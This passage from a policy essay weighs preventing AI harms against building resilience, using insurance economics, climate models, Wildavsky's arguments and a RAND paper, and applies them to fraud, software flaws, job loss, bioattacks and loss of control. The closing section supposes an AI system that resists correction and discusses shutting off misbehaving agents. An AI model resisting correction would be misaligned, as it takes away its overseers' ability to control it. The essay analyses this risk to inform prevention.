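| Loss with defences in place | 28 | 84 |
| Value of prevention without defences | 5 | 5 |
| Value of prevention with these defences | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Value of prevention with perfect defences | 0.5 | 4 |

If prevention costs 2, it is worth buying in both cases before the defences exist, but only in the second case afterwards. A government that thinks the two cases are equally likely should still buy it after the defences exist, because its average value is then 2.8.

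The absolute size of the remaining loss matters more than the share that defences remove. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening and would kill 10 million people, defences that save 90 percent of them would still leave 1 million deaths. Halving the chance of the attack would then save another 5,000 lives on average.

Averages leave out people's dislike of risk. Courbage's survey reports that, in the basic model, more cautious people always spend more on reliable self-insurance but not always on self-protection, or prevention. That is because someone who pays for prevention and suffers the loss anyway ends up worse off than if they had paid nothing. For rare losses, though, caution tends to favour prevention. If self-insurance may also fail, more cautious people may want less of it for the same reason. Most defences against advanced AI are still unproven, so a cautious government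 has no general reason to prefer them to prevention.

### When prevention makes adaptation work

The formula assumes that defences work no matter when the attack comes. If they need time to take effect, prevention can make adaptation more valuable, and the two become complements.

Suppose that, in the first case in the table, the defences need 24 months but the capability spreads after 15, and any attack comes immediately after that. Defences alone leave the expected loss at 10 because they aren't ready in time. A nine-month delay alone also leaves it at 10, because the same attack comes nine months later. With both, the defences are ready when the capability spreads, and the expected loss falls by 7.2 to 2.8.

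An eight-month delay would be useless in this example, and a two-year delay would be no better than a nine-month one. Real defences come into use gradually, so the value of a delay would rise more smoothly with its length. Still, the example supports something close to Toner's position that the right length of a delay depends on how much defensive work remains.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that if nonproliferation gains only a few months, investing in resilience is the urgent priority. That follows if nobody has started on the defences, but if they are nearly finished, a few months may be enough to complete them.

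Prevention can also make adaptation easier. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) imagine an island that floods every other year and can build dikes and stockpile food for the flood years. To stockpile 100 tonnes without dikes, the island must set it all aside in the one dry year before each flood. With six-foot dikes, it floods every sixth year and needs to set aside only 20 tonnes in each dry year. With 15-foot dikes, it floods every eleventh year and needs to set aside only 10.

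A government can easily miss this benefit if one agency builds the dikes and another stockpiles food. Once the stockpile makes flood years as comfortable as dry ones, the dike agency sees no gain from having fewer floods, and the savings on food appear in the other agency's budget. Ihori and McGuire show that if a country can insure itself at a fair price and doesn't coordinate insurance with prevention, it will build no dikes. They call this self-inflicted moral hazard, because the country isn't passing costs on to an outsider.

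This result is theoretical, and a real government would probably notice the floods. But Ihori and McGuire think most governments do treat the two tasks as separate. The same could happen with AI if one ministry paid for cyber defences while another decided whether to restrict models.

### What climate models choose

Climate economists have built models that choose mitigation and adaptation together. *AD-DICE* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) adds adaptation to DICE, the model in which damage at a given temperature is a fixed share of income. If P is the fraction of damage that adaptation removes, its cost is

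$$\frac{\text{cost of adaptation}}{\text{output}} = 0.115\,P^{3.6}$$

Removing the first 15 percent of the damage costs about 0.01 percent of output, and removing a third costs about 0.2 percent. The best plan removes a third on average and never more than 45 percent. Extrapolating the model's cost curve puts the cost of removing 80 percent at about 5 percent of output. At 2.3°C of warming, damage without adaptation is slightly under 2 percent of output in the model, so removing 80 percent of it would cost more than three times what it saved. *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2009) also warns that substantial over-investment in adaptation can be very harmful because costs rise so steeply.

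Adaptation and mitigation are substitutes in this model, but the best plan uses both because the cheapest measures of each kind are worth taking before the expensive measures of the other. Some climate economists therefore call the two complements, but using both doesn't mean that one makes the other more valuable. The OECD study *Economic aspects of adaptation to climate change* finds that each can partly make up for too little of the other, within the limits to adaptation.

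In AD-DICE, adaptation reduces damage more than mitigation does until about 2100, after which mitigation reduces it more. Mitigation still has to start early, because emission cuts take decades to reduce damage, while many kinds of adaptation help immediately. *Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2010) concludes that mitigation should begin immediately and adaptation somewhat later.

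In AD-DICE, a planner who could use only adaptation or only emission cuts would do better with adaptation. But the model leaves out irreversible changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. *Choosing the optimal climate change policy in the presence of catastrophic risk* (Bosello, De Cian and Ferranna, 2012) adds a catastrophe to a similar model with 12 regions, each acting in its own interest. In the main case, the catastrophe destroys a quarter of every region's income and has a 16 percent chance of happening at 3°C above the temperature in 2000. The paper compares total emission cuts up to 2100 with and without the option to adapt.

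| Loss of income in the catastrophe | Chance at 3°C | Change in emission cuts when regions can also adapt |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | – | −48% |
| 10% | 16% | −3.4% |
| 25% | 16% | −0.6% |
| 25% | 35% | +0.1% |
| 99% | 16% | +1.0% |

Adaptation replaces almost half of the emission cuts when there is no catastrophe. It replaces hardly any when there is one, and in the last two rows regions cut emissions very slightly more when they can also adapt.

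This result depends on Bosello and colleagues' assumption that adaptation can't reduce either the chance or the size of the catastrophe, so the whole catastrophic loss belongs to U. The model shows how much a large U matters, but gives no evidence that U is large. The 48 percent can also give an exaggerated impression, because self-interested regions cut emissions very little when there is no catastrophe. Even in the main case with a catastrophe, their cuts lower its chance in 2100 only from 17 to 15 percent.

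For AI, the equivalent question is whether defences can reduce the worst outcomes. Success against everyday fraud says little about that.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known general case for resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared it with anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them. He thought people predict dangers badly, so a government that tries to prevent everything it can imagine will spend most of its money on things that would never have happened, and will block technologies that would have made people safer. He preferred to build up wealth, knowledge and organisations that can deal with whatever occurs, and to learn by trial and error.

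Suppose a government has 100 to spend on protection against ten equally likely dangers, exactly one of which will happen. A specific measure works fully against one danger and not at all against the others. General resources, such as emergency staff and spare hospital beds, work half as well but against all ten. Dividing the money equally among ten specific measures gives 10 units of useful protection, while spending it all on general resources gives 50. But if the government could predict the right danger 80 percent of the time, spending everything on the measure against the danger it predicts would give 80 on average.

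Wildavsky accepted this exception. He favoured anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. He leaned towards resilience when only one of these conditions holds, and favoured relying on it when neither does.

These conditions don't account for how bad the first failure would be. Loss of control over advanced AI is hard to predict and nobody is sure how to prevent it, so following Wildavsky's rule would mean relying on resilience against a danger that people might not survive even once. In his own account of trial and error, people face small dangers in order to avoid large ones, which works only if the small ones come first.

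A supporter of Wildavsky could answer that prevention is also a gamble when nobody knows what works, because a ban might stop research that would have found a remedy. This is a good objection to permanent bans, but a temporary measure offers a middle course. Courbage and colleagues define precaution as a prudent and temporary measure taken while people don't yet know the risk well but expect to learn more.

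Suppose an AI model has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, and releasing it brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe. Waiting a year reduces that benefit to 9. The table shows the average result in two cases, one where an unsafe release does irreversible harm of 100 and one where people can withdraw the model after harm of 10.

| | Release now | Wait and find out whether it is safe | Wait and learn nothing |
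|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | 4.5 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Reversible harm | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.1 |

If the harm is irreversible, waiting is much better even though an immediate release has a positive expected value. Trial and error is better when the harm is reversible, as Wildavsky would expect. In both cases, waiting without learning anything is a mistake, so a government that delays a release should be able to say which tests it will run in the meantime.

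### Resilience as a national advantage

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, July 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, presents resilience as a way for countries to compete. It builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. Jackson expects such accidents to be frequent as companies connect AI agents to these systems. A country's success then depends on how much benefit it keeps after losses from accidents, so the first country to build advanced AI could still fall behind a more resilient one.

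Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose losses are 5 percent lower than the leader's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and the leader loses 98 of that to accidents, keeping 2. The runner-up starts five years later, loses about 93 a year and keeps about 7, so its total overtakes the leader's roughly two years after it starts. But if the leader lost only 20 a year to accidents, the runner-up would need 400 years to catch up. The competitive argument is therefore strong only if AI does nearly as much harm as good, or more. Jackson's scenarios are also hypothetical.

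Many of the practical proposals make sense anyway. Jackson wants data centres to be able to shut off one customer's AI without cutting off the others, and utilities to remain able to run without AI. Companies could limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour. State and local governments could check in advance whether they have the legal power to disconnect a facility that is causing damage. Most of these measures work even if nobody yet knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or a malfunctioning agent caused the incident.

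The paper sets aside the most extreme scenarios, and Jackson writes that this choice "should not be read as an argument against prevention". It therefore supports funding resilience for accidents that a nation can absorb, but doesn't argue that resilience could replace prevention for those it can't. It also leaves out how costs and benefits are divided within a country.

### Six conditions

These arguments, together with the evidence on timing and unequal protection, suggest six things to check before letting resilience replace prevention.

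| Condition | Resilience can do more of the work if | Prevention matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | People can repair or compensate for most of the loss | Much of the loss is death or a permanent loss of control |
| Lead time | Defences will be in use before the capability spreads | Slow work, such as new laws or factories, remains |
| Repeated small failures | Early failures are common, visible and mild | The first serious failure could be a catastrophe |
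| Reach of protection | The people at risk have the defences | Many of them can't afford or install them |
| Response to defences | The hazard stays the same | Attackers look for a way around |
| Cost of prevention | Prevention would block many good uses or soon stop working | A narrow or temporary measure would be enough |

Reversibility comes first among the table's conditions because it sets the minimum value of prevention, so counting how many conditions a harm meets would be a poor way to use the table. A lack of lead time justifies a delay only until the defences are ready. Funding can often extend protection to people who lack it, but until it does, they still depend on prevention.

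Past success is a weaker guide to future success when a hazard responds to defences. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) discusses this problem in the case of terrorists, who may turn to more vulnerable targets.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main concern is the burdens that prevention imposes. They think a government needs a stronger justification when it restricts something before any harm has occurred, when it burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and when it bypasses the normal legislative process. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Nuclear nonproliferation has been very expensive, even though enriched uranium is easier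 to control than AI.

Their argument is strongest against broad and permanent controls. They regard American export controls on chips, for example, as a modest intervention.

### Five harms

The conditions lead to different answers for different harms.

| Harm | Loss that defences can't undo | Condition most in doubt | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | Small for most victims | Reach of protection | Resilience can replace most prevention |
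| Software flaws | Usually small, but large in hospitals and power grids | Lead time | Resilience, with short delays |
| Job loss | Moderate | Reach of protection | Mostly adaptation, if somebody pays for it |
| Biological attack | Very large | Lead time and reversibility | Both, for as long as the danger lasts |
| Loss of control | Possibly everything | Survivable early failures | Mainly prevention |

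Online fraud is the easiest case for relying on resilience. Banks see thousands of attempts a day, so they learn quickly, and they can refund victims. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money to criminals, up to £85,000. A refund doesn't recover the money from the criminal, but it protects the victim and gives banks a reason to stop further fraud. Restricting AI models to prevent fraud would also hinder honest uses, because writing a fraudulent email takes the same skills as writing an honest one. Fraudsters adapt to defences, but no single fraud is a disaster for society. The conclusion would be different for people whose bank neither stops the fraud nor refunds them.

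**Software flaws** are also repairable, and defenders have already fixed large numbers of them with AI. The difficulty is the time between a flaw's discovery and the last clinic installing the patch. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security tests for these organisations and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems. Restricting access to a model for a few months would be valuable if that work happened in the meantime, as in the example of the nine-month delay. Permanent restriction would be harder to justify, since publicly available models soon catch up and defenders would lose a useful tool. An attack that could black out a region in winter is an exception, because people would die before engineers restored the power. Access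 to models capable of such attacks should stay restricted until operators have tested their backups.

**Job loss** differs from the other harms because it often comes from the same use of AI that brings the benefit. Jackson points out that replacing workers is one of the main ways AI is supposed to raise output. Prevention would therefore mean giving up part of the gain, whereas honest people lose nothing when a fraudster is stopped. Money can also make up for much of the loss. One American programme paid older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would have received $5,000 a year.

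Adaptation to job loss has often failed to help the people who need it. After the China shock, the affected places regained jobs, but most of the workers who had lost theirs didn't recover their earnings. The case against slowing AI adoption to protect jobs is good only if the government actually compensates the workers who lose them. Without compensation, slower adoption at least lets more of the change happen through retirement and new careers.

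**A biological attack** fails most of the conditions. Deaths are irreversible, developing vaccines and building factories takes time, and a serious attack may come without any milder ones to learn from. An attacker can also choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover. Resilience is still very valuable. Jackson argues that it would be critical in the first phase of an AI-assisted pandemic, before other responses are available, and the same preparations help against natural diseases.

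Kapoor and Narayanan would try to block the physical steps of an attack, for example by screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. They could make restrictions on AI models less valuable, but probably not worthless, because a single successful attempt could kill so many people. Prevention can also be fairly narrow, since a developer could limit detailed help with dangerous viruses to verified researchers and leave nearly all other users unaffected. The restriction should stay in place after the first round of defensive work, whereas a delay for an ordinary software flaw could end then.

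**Loss of control** may be manageable through resilience alone if people have delegated too much to an AI system that still obeys them. Jackson's proposals for shutting off a single AI system and running utilities by hand would help in that case, and also against agents that misbehave in clumsy ways.

If an AI system could resist correction, nearly all of the loss would fall under U, so even excellent defences against smaller incidents would hardly reduce the value of prevention. Prevention means research on making models behave as intended, testing models before companies give them more power, and a pace of development that leaves time for both. None of these is certain to work. Developers can still learn from small failures, but they need to find them in tests, while they can still switch the system off.
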